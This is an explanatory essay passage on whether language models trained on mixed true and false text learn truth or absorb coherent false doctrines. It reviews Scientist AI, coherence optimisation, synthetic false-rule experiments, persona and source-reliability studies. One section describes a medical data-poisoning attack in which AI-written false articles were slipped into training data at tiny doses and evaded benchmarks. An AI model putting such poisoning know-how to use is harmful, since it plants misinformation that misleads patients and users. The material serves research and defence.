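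The system then has to explain why the page said so. For every communication act that asserts a claim, the design requires a *latent variable* (a hidden quantity that the system must infer) representing whether the claim is true. A component called the Explainer proposes further hidden causes, and another called the Predictor assigns each a probability. The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from starting with a broad prior and updating on all the records. A user could then ask either what flat-earthers say about falling objects or why objects fall, and get a different answer to each.

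In principle, this design can handle dependent testimony. The records include the source and the date, so the Predictor can learn which sources are reliable. Its causal models can also let one statement influence later ones, in which case five copies of a web page would have one cause and count as roughly one piece of evidence. An ordinary language model may develop something like a truth variable if that helps it predict text, as Ravfogel and colleagues argue, but its training does not require one.

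The proposal is a set of requirements, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues do not provide the program that sorts the sources, and the sorting involves difficult judgements. They treat published scientific theories as communication acts, yet their example of a verified fact is that the earth orbits the sun, which nobody measures directly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Both claims are true, but a chemist in 1750 following the same instructions might have entered the release of phlogiston as a verified fact. The system would then have started from the false theory instead of inferring whether it was true.

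### Whether factual explanations win

The Predictor must have a variable for the truth of each claim, but it could leave that variable unused and explain flat-earth pages entirely by what flat-earthers tend to say. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, given enough data, the most probable causal models typically give factual variables a central role (Assumption 4.10).

They argue that a model should predict people's statements better if it includes the relevant facts, because people's beliefs generally result from the state of the world. Including facts also helps with compression. One fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many people write about the compound in different contexts and languages, whereas a model without the fact needs a separate explanation for each. Finally, facts constrain each other. Two contradictory claims cannot both be true,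 even when the records of people making them are accurate.

This works well for chemistry, but a coherent false system also compresses its adherents' text. The hypothesis that people born in early August are proud explains many horoscopes at once. So does the hypothesis that astrologers believe this, which is almost the same length. Horoscopes provide no evidence for one over the other, because astrologers would write the same text in either case. The causal part of the argument is also weakest here, since most astrologers learned that Leos are proud from other astrologers, not by observing Leos. Even if the assumption holds, the model could still be wrong, because the assumption is only that factual variables will be prominent, not that the model will assign them the right values.

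One reply is that direct measurements favour the true theory. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to weight competing theories by their consistency with directly observed evidence, and the claim that the earth accelerates upward shows how this could work. An acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared would make objects fall just as they do in most people's experience. But the measured acceleration of falling objects at sea level varies from about 9.780 at the equator to 9.832 at the poles. A rigid disc would produce the same value everywhere, so a flat-earth theory would have to store the variation separately, which would take up to 5.7 bits per reading if the instruments are accurate to 0.001, or up to 5,700 bits for a thousand readings. For a rotating, slightly flattened globe, one formula based on latitude predicts most of the variation. A flat-earther could propose an additional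 force, but that would lengthen the theory too.

The reply is therefore strong for the flat earth and weaker for doctrines that contradict few measurements. Controlled tests of astrology and homeopathy exist, but they are a small part of what people have written about either subject. For some claims about Princess Diana's death, there may be no decisive measurement. The correct posterior would then be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient.

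They call Assumption 4.10 an unproven empirical premise and suggest testing it by inspecting the Explainer's hypotheses and comparing answers to factual questions with answers about what people say. Those tests require a trained system. Experiments on ordinary language models can only show whether something similar to the truth variable develops without the special records.

### Coherence as a training goal

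Some researchers also use coherence to improve models. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse methods that raise a model's accuracy without new correct answers, for instance by having copies of the model debate each other. They argue that these methods exactly or approximately search for the set of answers with the highest *coherence*, which is the log probability of the whole set under some prior, usually a pretrained model. To calculate it, they add the log probability of the first answer, that of the second given the first, and so on. With the sign reversed, the total is the number of bits needed to describe the set, so the most coherent set is also the most compressible.

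In one illustration, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70 percent are split equally among four combinations of other sauces, at 17.5 percent each. Mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for either food, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. If mayonnaise stood for a conspiracy theory, the example would be an objection to the method, because the method could favor the beliefs of a united minority over those of a divided majority.

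Qiu and colleagues respond to this objection by pointing out that the search begins with a pretrained model. That model has already learned a great deal about the world, so most sets of answers that contradict its training text have low coherence from the start. They also expect models that reason better to detect hidden inconsistencies. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of answers.

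The reply's strength depends on how many questions the search covers and how much the mainstream agrees. Suppose a conspiracy theory has 1 percent of the prior and its adherents always give the same answers. The mainstream has the other 99 percent, and on each question, independently, 80 percent of it supports the most common answer. For a single question, the mainstream answer is far more probable. For 21 questions, the most probable set of mainstream answers has a probability of 0.99 × 0.8²¹, or about 0.009, which is less than the conspiracy theory's 0.01. If 99.9 percent of the mainstream agrees on each question, it takes about 4,600 questions for the conspiracy theory's answers to become the most probable set. The reply is therefore convincing for well-established facts and less so for questions where reliable sources disagree. Disagreement among adherents lowers the probability of a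 false system's answers in the same way, so homeopathy would be more likely to come out on top than the many theories about Diana's death.

This problem arises because the method looks for the single most coherent set. If it instead drew sets at random in proportion to their probability, it would return the conspiracy theory only 1 percent of the time. Qiu and colleagues recommend a similar precaution, along with stopping early, because they found that too much optimisation can be harmful. In one experiment, a small model repeatedly answered 100 school mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. With the best setting, its accuracy rose from 25 percent to 36 percent after 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 46 percent, a figure somewhat exaggerated by choosing the best round afterwards. They also warn that the loss of accuracy has no limit if the questions concentrate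 on a subject that the original training barely covered, as they might in the first days after a plane crash.

Another of their experiments provides some evidence that coherence can expose falsehood. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for honest solutions to mathematics problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. When a much smaller model judged the solutions directly, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. When it instead measured how much the solutions to about five related problems helped predict each other, the honest ones scored higher. But they asked GPT-5 only to make the wrong solutions convincing, without requiring it to apply the same false rule to every problem. Wrong solutions that all followed one rule would more closely resemble a conspiracy theory or a pseudoscience, and would be a much harder test of the method.

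## Small models trained on true and false rules mixed together

Krestnikov ran this harder kind of test by training models on wrong solutions that all follow one false rule. In the main experiments, the models were trained from scratch only on text generated for the study, so they could not have learned elsewhere which solutions were right. The first version of the study, from March 2026, used a measure of model preference that exaggerated the preference for correct answers. The fourth version, from November 2026, replaces that measure and withdraws several claims that depended on it.

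### The training text and the models

The problems cover multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and finding derivatives. The main collection gives both a correct and a wrong solution to every problem, with nothing to mark which is correct.

The errors in the wrong solutions are either random or coherent. Coherent errors come from one false rule for each type of problem. One such rule replaces a × b with a × (b − 1), so that 10 × 5 = 40 and 12 × 9 = 96.

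The models in the main experiments have the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and read text one character at a time. They have between 3.5 million and 86 million *parameters* (weights). Later experiments used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The study includes more than 500 training runs, and most results are averages over two to four runs with different random starting points.

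### Counting every possible error

The obvious test is to check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a problem's correct solution than to a wrong one. The percentage of problems on which it does so is its *pair accuracy*. This measure works well if each problem has only one possible wrong solution, but random errors can take many forms.

Suppose that half of the training text's answers to 7 × 8 are correct and the other half are random errors, split equally among 54, 55, 57 and 58. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives 56 a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer 12.5 percent. Its pair accuracy is 100 percent, because 56 is more probable than whichever wrong answer the experimenter picks, even though the model assigns half of its probability to errors.

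Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced. The result is the *aggregate share*:

S = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ))

For 7 × 8, this is 50 / (50 + 4 × 12.5), or 50 percent. The baseline is 50 percent however many forms the error can take, because each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A share above 50 percent means the model favours the correct solution more than its training text did. For the main collection, the study measures the share on the training problems, where this baseline is exact.

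### Random errors

For the model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had an aggregate share of 59.0 percent against random errors, and 59.4 percent on a second, independent collection. The model therefore gave the correct solution about 1.4 times the probability of all the wrong ones combined. When the comparison included only the one wrong solution that had been drawn, the correct solution's share rose to 77.6 percent, and pair accuracy was 87.4 percent. Compared with the aggregate share, these last two figures overstate the excess over 50 percent by a factor of three to four.

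Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on the main collection. The gaps Krestnikov reports between pair accuracy and aggregate share imply aggregate shares of only about 12, 22 and 36 percent for models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters. A model that cannot work out an answer spreads its probability over many candidates, nearly all of them wrong. This lowers its share, so a low share does not mean that small models favour errors. The same problem may affect the 86-million-parameter models to some extent, in which case 59 percent is an underestimate.

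In another test, the models wrote solutions themselves. The 86-million-parameter models got 79.5 percent of derivatives right after training on random errors and 56.5 percent after training on coherent errors. The corresponding figures were 70.4 and 38.3 percent for factoring problems, and 61.0 and 45.7 percent for equations. Multi-step arithmetic was too hard to be informative, since even the models trained on random errors never completed it correctly.

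These differences matter more to a user than the aggregate share does, because a user sees one answer, not a list of probabilities. A model that only reproduces frequencies will still write the correct answer, 56, if it always picks its most probable answer, because the other half of the probability is split among different errors. Users can therefore get correct answers when the errors vary, even if the model has no preference for truth. The same could be true of theories about Princess Diana's death, whose supporters are split among several stories, but not of homeopathy, whose practitioners mostly give the same answers.

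### A single false rule

The correct solution had an aggregate share of 43.5 to 48.8 percent against a coherent false rule, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to the length of the solutions rather than to a preference for the false rule. A solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its characters, so shorter solutions tend to score higher, and the false solutions were an average of 0.58 characters shorter. For example, one false rule gives 96 for 12 × 9, which is a digit shorter than the correct 108.

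For problems whose two solutions had the same length, the share rose to between 46.7 and 49.3 percent. In a second collection, which mixes correct and wrong solutions without giving both for each problem, the share was between 49.3 and 49.9 percent. Splitting the text into larger pieces than single characters also brought the smallest models closer to 50 percent. Length therefore seems to explain most of the shortfall, and the models gave the true and false rules about equal probability.

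This agrees with the description-length argument, under which a true rule has no advantage over a false one of similar length. Larger models were also no better at rejecting the false rule, across sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. This is unsurprising, because the only difference between the two rules in the text is that one of them is true.

An earlier version of the study also included simple false rules that do not form a consistent algebra. The smallest models preferred the correct solution in 49 percent of pairs, which is close to chance. In these small models, extending to new cases seems to have been enough for the false rules to compete with the true ones, even though the false rules did not support one another. A model might therefore easily learn a doctrine whose parts contradict each other, as long as each part is predictable.

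### How often the false rule appears

If a true and a false rule are equally easy to learn, their frequency in the text should determine which one a model follows. Krestnikov tested this with 3.5-million-parameter models on the second collection. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. That share rose to 85 percent when 70 percent of the solutions were false, and to 90 percent when 80 percent were.

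Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution, but it shows only which answer a model finds more probable, not by how much. A model that exactly reproduced a 40/60 mixture would give the false answer a probability of 60 percent on every problem, so it would prefer that answer in every pair. The models usually followed the majority, but the figure of 72 percent is not evidence that they exaggerated the majority view.

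Random errors have a different effect. Another experiment used 86-million-parameter models, and each problem came with one correct solution and one, two or four wrong ones. With K wrong solutions, the baseline for the aggregate share is 1/(K + 1).

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Baseline | Aggregate share of the correct solution | Excess over baseline | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 6.3 points | 88.7% |
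| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 11.6 points | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 points | 76.3% |

The first row is slightly below the 59.0 percent reported earlier because this experiment used a less strictly selected set of problems. Pair accuracy falls as errors become more common, but the excess over the baseline does not shrink, including on problems with solutions of equal length, so the fall does not show that the models lose their preference for the correct solution. With four errors for each correct solution, the models assigned almost two-thirds of their probability to errors but still ranked the correct solution above a single wrong one in about three-quarters of pairs.

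For real doctrines, the relevant frequency is probably how often a claim appears among texts that answer a particular question, not how often it appears in the whole training collection. Round-earth text far outnumbers flat-earth text on almost any question about distances. But most text about the character of people born in early August comes from astrologers, because few other people write about the subject.

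### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The most striking claim in the first version was about false systems with competing rules. For each type of problem, Krestnikov wrote several false rules and picked one at random for each wrong solution. Pair accuracy rose from 46.6 percent with one false rule to 77.6 percent with two and 88.3 percent with ten, even after a correction that tested each model on the kind of errors it had trained on. A false system seemed to lose most of its influence on a model as soon as it had a competing version. If so, disagreements such as the one between the two zodiacs would reduce astrology's influence on models.

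But a model without any preference would produce a similar jump. If two false rules are equally common, each false answer has a frequency of 25 percent and the correct answer has 50, so the correct answer is more likely than either false one. With ten false rules, each false answer has 5 percent. When Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the false answers, the correct answer's share stayed flat or fell as the number of false rules increased. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which was meant to show that description length causes the preference for correct answers. The paper's latest version treats both experiments as negative results and describes compression as a motivation for the study, not as a mechanism it measured.

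A related claim was that models trained on random errors still favour correct solutions when 90 percent of the solutions are wrong. An earlier version reported a pair accuracy of 67 percent for this mixture, and a re-evaluation gave 59.9 percent. Again, frequency alone can explain an accuracy above 50 percent. If the wrong solutions are split evenly among ten errors, each error appears 9 percent of the time, less often than the correct answer at 10 percent.

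At 86 million parameters, the difference between random errors and a single false rule remains after these corrections, because the aggregate share measures both in the same way. But the difference is much smaller than it appeared in the first version, and its cause is still unknown.

### When a model can predict which false rule applies

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. Suppose two false rules for multiplication produce the wrong solutions. If a coin toss decides which rule produces each one, no model can predict the choice. But if, for example, the first rule always applies to even numbers and the second to odd ones, a model can learn which to expect. Krestnikov calls whatever decides between the rules the *selector*. The experiment compared selectors that a model can learn with ones it cannot, scoring the same set of false answers in both cases.

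The correct solution had a share of about 55 percent when the selector was unpredictable and about 43 percent when it was learnable. This experiment used the larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, so the effect isn't confined to very small networks. Unlike in the withdrawn experiments, the number of possible false answers stays the same, so splitting them up cannot explain the difference.

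Although the correct answer's share was only 43 percent, it was still more probable than the false answer that the selector pointed to. The false answers together had about 57 percent, so at least 14 percent must have gone to answers that the selector ruled out, which suggests that the models had learned the selector only partly. Krestnikov also warns that the two training collections differ in other respects, and has not explained why the share falls below 50 percent instead of stopping there.

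Even so, the experiment suggests that disagreements within a doctrine may do little to keep a model from learning it if something in the text indicates which version comes next. The word "Vedic", for example, indicates which of the two zodiacs an astrologer will use, whereas a plane crash gives less indication of which enemy a conspiracy writer will blame.

The finding that models do not filter out rule-based errors has an exception. One corruption in the study followed a single rule, but the model still gave the correct solution a higher probability. This may be because a rule can be easy to state but hard for a network to apply. For instance, adding the sum of the digits to every answer takes a short instruction but several extra steps of calculation, whereas a × (b − 1) takes little more work than ordinary multiplication. Whatever the cause, the length of a false system's rules is not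 enough to predict how well a network will learn it.

### Errors that fail a check

False belief systems in the real world face contrary evidence, so an earlier version of the study added observations to the training text. After a false calculation that 10 × 5 = 40, for example, the text might report that somebody counted 50 items. This made almost no difference, even when half of the problems came with observations. On problems without observations, the models still preferred the correct solution in only about half of pairs. This is probably because the false rule always gives an answer too low by the first number, so a model can learn the mismatch as one more pattern.

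Including a check in the problem had more effect. In these *chained* problems, the solution continues with a second calculation that tests the first, for example by substituting the answer back into an equation. The test leaves no discrepancy if the first calculation is correct, but otherwise leaves one that depends on the numbers in the problem. The smallest models preferred the correct chain in 70.9 percent of pairs, compared with 47.2 percent for ordinary coherent errors. When the researcher kept the same types of problem but removed the second calculation, the figure was 44.3 percent.

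The effect varied with the type of check. Pair accuracy was 96 percent when the models reversed a chain of arithmetic, but only 35 percent when they used the slope of a curve to predict a nearby point. The slope check is approximate, so even the correct solution leaves a small discrepancy.

Pair accuracy on chained problems fell to 64.2 percent at 12 million parameters and 60.5 percent at 86 million. Krestnikov declines to conclude from this that larger models learn to ignore the check. In the random-error experiments, pair accuracy exceeded the aggregate share by 53 points in the smallest models and 28 in the largest, and a similar narrowing could by itself explain the decline on chained problems. The study did not measure the aggregate share for those problems.

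These results suggest that a contact point is more useful against a false system if a model cannot easily predict the mismatch. Flight times may therefore be less useful against flat-earth theory when the model is more capable. The theory's errors look irregular from one route to the next, but they all follow from the difference between two formulas for distance, which a sufficiently capable model could learn. Such a model could predict both the flight time a flat-earther would calculate and the one in a timetable, but it would still need some reason to treat the timetable as correct.

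### Swapping names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov tested ordinary language by training models on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, each mixed with a version that had different names, places or dates. When the replacements followed a fixed pattern, so that each paragraph had only one false version, the models preferred the true paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs. As with the mathematics problems, they showed no preference for the truth, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

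With random replacements, pair accuracy was about 70 percent. The study does not interpret this figure, because a model that only reproduced frequencies would score nearly 100 percent. An attempt to compare the probability of the true version with that of all the false versions combined also failed. A paragraph with one replaced name had an average of 2,764 possible false versions, and even tiny probabilities for each add up. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have given nearly all their probability to the true version, but they gave it less than 6 percent.

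The aggregate share works better when there is only one false version. On such paragraphs, models trained with fixed replacements gave the true version an average of 52.4 percent, again close to the baseline. This is weak evidence, because only 25 of the test paragraphs had true and false versions of equal length. Training on text about a small invented world, with 50 objects and 15 rules about them, produced results similar to those from Wikipedia. The smallest models preferred the true description in 46.6 percent of pairs after training on coherent errors and 57.7 percent after random ones, though the usual problem with pair accuracy affects the second figure.

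Models therefore do not reject a consistent falsehood in either mathematics or simple prose. The evidence that they prefer truth to random errors comes only from mathematics, where a model can work out the correct solution by following a rule. A model usually cannot work out a person's birthplace from other people's birthplaces, so for such facts the truth may be no more predictable than the error.

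The study is also hard to apply to real training text for other reasons. Its wrong solutions look the same as the correct ones, whereas conspiracy pages have a recognisable vocabulary. The models also lack the large body of independent knowledge that most pseudoscience conflicts with, and one check at the end of a problem is a poor substitute. Finally, the models between 1.12 and 3.08 billion parameters trained on less than half of their text, and only once, so longer training might change the results. The experiments are best read as showing what next-word prediction does when a model has no evidence except the rules and how often they appear.

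### False medical articles in ordinary training text

The closest experiment with realistic misinformation is by Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes it as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of texts. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The topics appear in about 4.5 percent of the Pile's documents.

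Researchers replaced some of the training text with false medical articles written by AI, then compared models trained on the altered collections with models trained on the original. NYU Langone, New York University's medical centre, gives the example of a fabricated study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Unlike the mathematics problems, these false articles appeared alongside a large amount of accurate writing on the same subjects.

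In the first experiments, false articles replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one of the three fields. TechSpot reports that the models became more likely to repeat misinformation on the targeted topics and also produced more harmful content on medical topics that the false articles had not covered. This spillover might have occurred because the models learned a general tendency to give bad medical advice, or because the false articles damaged knowledge that several topics share. Only the second explanation would require the false claims to be connected in content.

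The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8 percent. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a p-value of 0.038. If the false articles had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in 26, so the evidence for harm at the smallest amount tested is not especially strong. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

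TechSpot reports that more than 7 percent of answers at the same dose contained incorrect information. This is the total error rate. The increase caused by the false articles is smaller, because a model trained on the original text would also have made some mistakes.

The dose of 0.001 percent is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines, so the false articles made up a larger share of the text on vaccines. If the 60 topics were equally common and never appeared in the same document, each would appear in about 0.075 percent of the collection, and the false articles would make up a little over 1 percent of the text on an average topic. This rough estimate suggests that the false claims were a small but not negligible share of the text on their own subject.

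The experiment varied the amount of false text, not how well the false claims fitted together, so it cannot show whether a consistent doctrine, such as homeopathy, would do more damage than the same number of unrelated medical errors. A direct test would be to train one model on articles that all follow a single false theory of disease and another on the same number of false articles with no common theory, then compare the models' answers on topics absent from both sets.

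Ordinary tests would probably miss the difference between the altered and unaltered models, which scored about the same on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used. A model can have a false belief about vaccines and still score well if few of the questions depend on that belief. According to TechSpot, changing the prompts and fine-tuning the models to follow instructions did not remove the harm.

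Checking the answers themselves worked better. The researchers built a program that picks out medical phrases in a model's answer and compares them with a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone reports that it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the program an F1 score of 85.7 percent, a measure that combines the proportion of harmful content caught with the proportion of warnings that were correct. The two figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm. The program can judge only the relationships its database covers, so it needs an independent record of facts, which next-word training does not supply.

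## Experiments on whether models use the source to keep claims apart

In Krestnikov's experiments, correct and wrong solutions looked alike, so a model could not infer from a solution's style what kind of author had written it. Real text usually contains *source cues*, features such as style, venue or date that indicate the author. A model could use these cues to associate a false system with the people who believe in it.

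### The persona hypothesis

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that authors who tend to be accurate also resemble each other in other ways, such as writing formally or agreeing on certain facts. It calls such a cluster of authors a *persona*. A model that can infer the persona from the start of a text can predict whether the rest will be accurate, even on a topic it has never seen that author write about.

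Joshi and colleagues first tested this on Alpaca, a small early chatbot, using questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the model's activations while it processed each question, before it began to answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with at most about 70 percent accuracy. Always guessing "untruthful" would have been right about 60 percent of the time, so the signal is fairly weak. The researchers think it reflects the question's style or a false assumption in it. For example, a question about the height of the ice wall suggests that a flat-earther is asking.

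Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent, whereas fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 percent. Facts about blood types can't teach a model about the climate, so they conclude that fine-tuning selected a persona the model had already learned. But they also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could have learned from the examples to answer "no". On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31 percent. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads to unrelated topics, a form of spillover, is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

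To find out where personas come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations that each began with an author's label. Every operator symbol had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1, depending on which meaning the author used. In one version of the data, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others the false ones. In the other, each author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, with little overlap between authors.

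In the test, the model answered for authors it had seen use only three of the four symbols. In the version with clear groups, its answers about the fourth symbol were true for a truthful author and false for an untruthful one. Without the groups, its answers were false even for an author who had been right about the other three symbols, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth.

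The researchers had chosen at random which meaning of each symbol to call true. The untruthful authors were as consistent as the truthful ones, so the model could learn that there were two groups but not which was right. Flat-earthers would likewise form a persona as easily as geographers do. This supports separation, as does the finding that probes could read both possible answers from the model's activations just before it answered. They read the true answer with at least 92 percent accuracy and the false one with at least 79 percent, compared with less than 48 percent for an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one, which suggests that fine-tuning could make a model truthful without removing the false system. However, every equation named its author, and most web text does not identify its source as clearly.

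### How tracking truthfulness lowers the loss

Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a model can learn to track truthfulness even without labels or stylistic cues. Each of their training examples lists a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the examples, both attributes are correct. The rest have random attributes, so the model can use the first attribute to predict whether the second will be correct.

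A model that ignores this clue gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that uses the clue gives it a probability of nearly 1 after a true statement and spreads its probability evenly after a false one. If there are many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is the benefit of identifying the source in the source-mixture formula when one source is accurate and the other is random. It is 1 bit per example if half of the examples are false and 0.08 bits if 1 percent are.

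The simplest model that learns this has a single layer. For each subject, the layer adds the attribute it has memorised and subtracts the subject itself. For each attribute in the text, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute. Leaving out the coefficients, the sum for a true statement about France is

Paris − France + France − Paris = 0

If the text says that the capital is Rome, the sum is

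Paris − France + Italy − Rome

and nothing cancels. The model adds this to its prediction for the second subject, then divides the total by its length, a step called *normalisation*. After a true statement the total is short, so the division leaves the prediction strong and the model is confident that Churchill was British. After a false statement the total is longer, the prediction comes out weaker, and the model spreads its probability more widely. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that normalisation also makes true and false statements separable by a flat boundary, which is what a truth probe looks for. The signal measures whether the text agrees with what the model has memorised.

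The model has to memorise the facts before it can compare anything with them, so training has two phases. In one experiment, researchers trained every part of a one-layer model on examples that were 99 percent true. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but at that point it still confidently predicted the correct attribute after a false statement. A probe could separate true from false statements only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. The second phase came later when false examples were rarer, and it never came when there were none. Small models trained on simple English statements went through the same two phases.

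There is also some evidence from ordinary pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, statements about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the direction from false to true to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again. They also tested saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training:

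| Training step | Statements completed correctly | Probe score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two phases overlap here, although uncertainty after false statements keeps growing after memorisation has nearly levelled off. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation produces the signal in Pythia. The results therefore support the idea that models track the truthfulness of a text, but not that they do so through normalisation.

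### Texts that mix facts with a false system

In the one-layer experiments, each text is either entirely true or entirely random, but flat-earth pages also contain many facts, such as real cities and flights. Suppose that 99 percent of the checkable statements on ordinary pages agree with what a model has memorised, compared with 80 percent on flat-earth pages. A false statement is then 20 times as likely on a flat-earth page as on an ordinary one, while a true statement is only 1.24 times as likely on an ordinary page. If the two kinds of page are equally common, ten true statements raise the probability that a page is ordinary from 50 to 89 percent. A writer who begins with real flight schedules and leaves the ice wall until the end would seem reliable for most of the page. But a single clear error would outweigh about 14 true statements.

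The model can detect an error only where it has memorised an answer. The claim that a certain homeopathic remedy suits restless patients, for example, contradicts nothing on most other pages. The signal should therefore be weakest for doctrines whose claims rarely overlap with what other pages cover.

Another difference is that the false attributes in these experiments are random errors, so the model memorises the true attribute. If most pages on a subject give a coherent false system's answer, the model will memorise that answer instead and treat a correct statement as the error. If only a minority of pages do, a large enough model could memorise both answers and use the context to choose between them. A false statement would then make the model confident in the false system's next claim, whereas in the one-layer experiments it makes the model less certain.

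A single signal for truthfulness would also be too crude, because people who believe the Earth is flat are usually right about unrelated facts, such as capital cities. A model with only one such signal would assign a lower probability to Paris being the capital of France after reading flat-earth claims about an ice wall. The test on Llama used only statements about languages, so it does not show how far this effect extends to other subjects.

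### Learning which sources are reliable

The source of a claim might also affect how much a model learns from it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about famous people, with each name replaced by an alias. Separate documents defined the aliases, for example, by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers to the questions (for example, that xyz was a queen), and those from the second never did.

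In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases from both sources, without any questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions came from the reliable source. Nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were correct, so the model must have carried over what it had learned about the sources. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger in bigger models.

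Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the sources less consistent, so that the first defined 95 percent of its aliases correctly and the second 5 percent. The model then relied more on the first source's wrong definitions than on the second source's correct ones, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions. A model could likewise rely on a few false claims because they appear in a mostly accurate publication. The researchers warn that widespread material such as conspiracy theories could mislead a model by seeming consistent.

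When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions from a new source than on those from the reliable one. Simple trust in the reliable source does not account for this, and the researchers could not explain it. When they combined the two stages, the model did best on definitions from the reliable source. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one.

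In the standard version of the experiment, probes could not identify which source had defined the alias from the model's activations during a question. A failed probe is weak evidence, but it suggests that the source affected how strongly the model learned a definition without the model storing which source gave it. Scientist AI's communication acts are meant to preserve that record. If a model learned flat-earth claims this way, it would learn them more weakly but would not keep them separate from other claims.

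### The preference for formal text

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied cues found in real text. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. They wrote the two sets in different styles and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on both. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to short statements of each version. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

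| Styles compared | How often the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model preferred newspapers over novels much more strongly for birth dates (80 percent) than for employers (55 percent). This preference remained when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the test. Larger models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly, and Pythia-6.9B chose the newspaper version 77 percent of the time.

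Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style if its claims usually agree with other text. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added biographies in a neutral style, most of which agreed with the first group. The model then also preferred the first group's claims about other people, who had no neutral biographies. When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. The model also learned to prefer the supported group when the only cue to a newspaper's group was whether its volume number was above or below 1,000.

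The preference for formal style disappeared when neutral biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported novels nine to one. Because all the people were invented, no version was true, so the model could only have learned which source agreed with the majority. If homeopathic journals mostly agree with the rest of what people write about homeopathy, a model could learn to rely on them in the same way.

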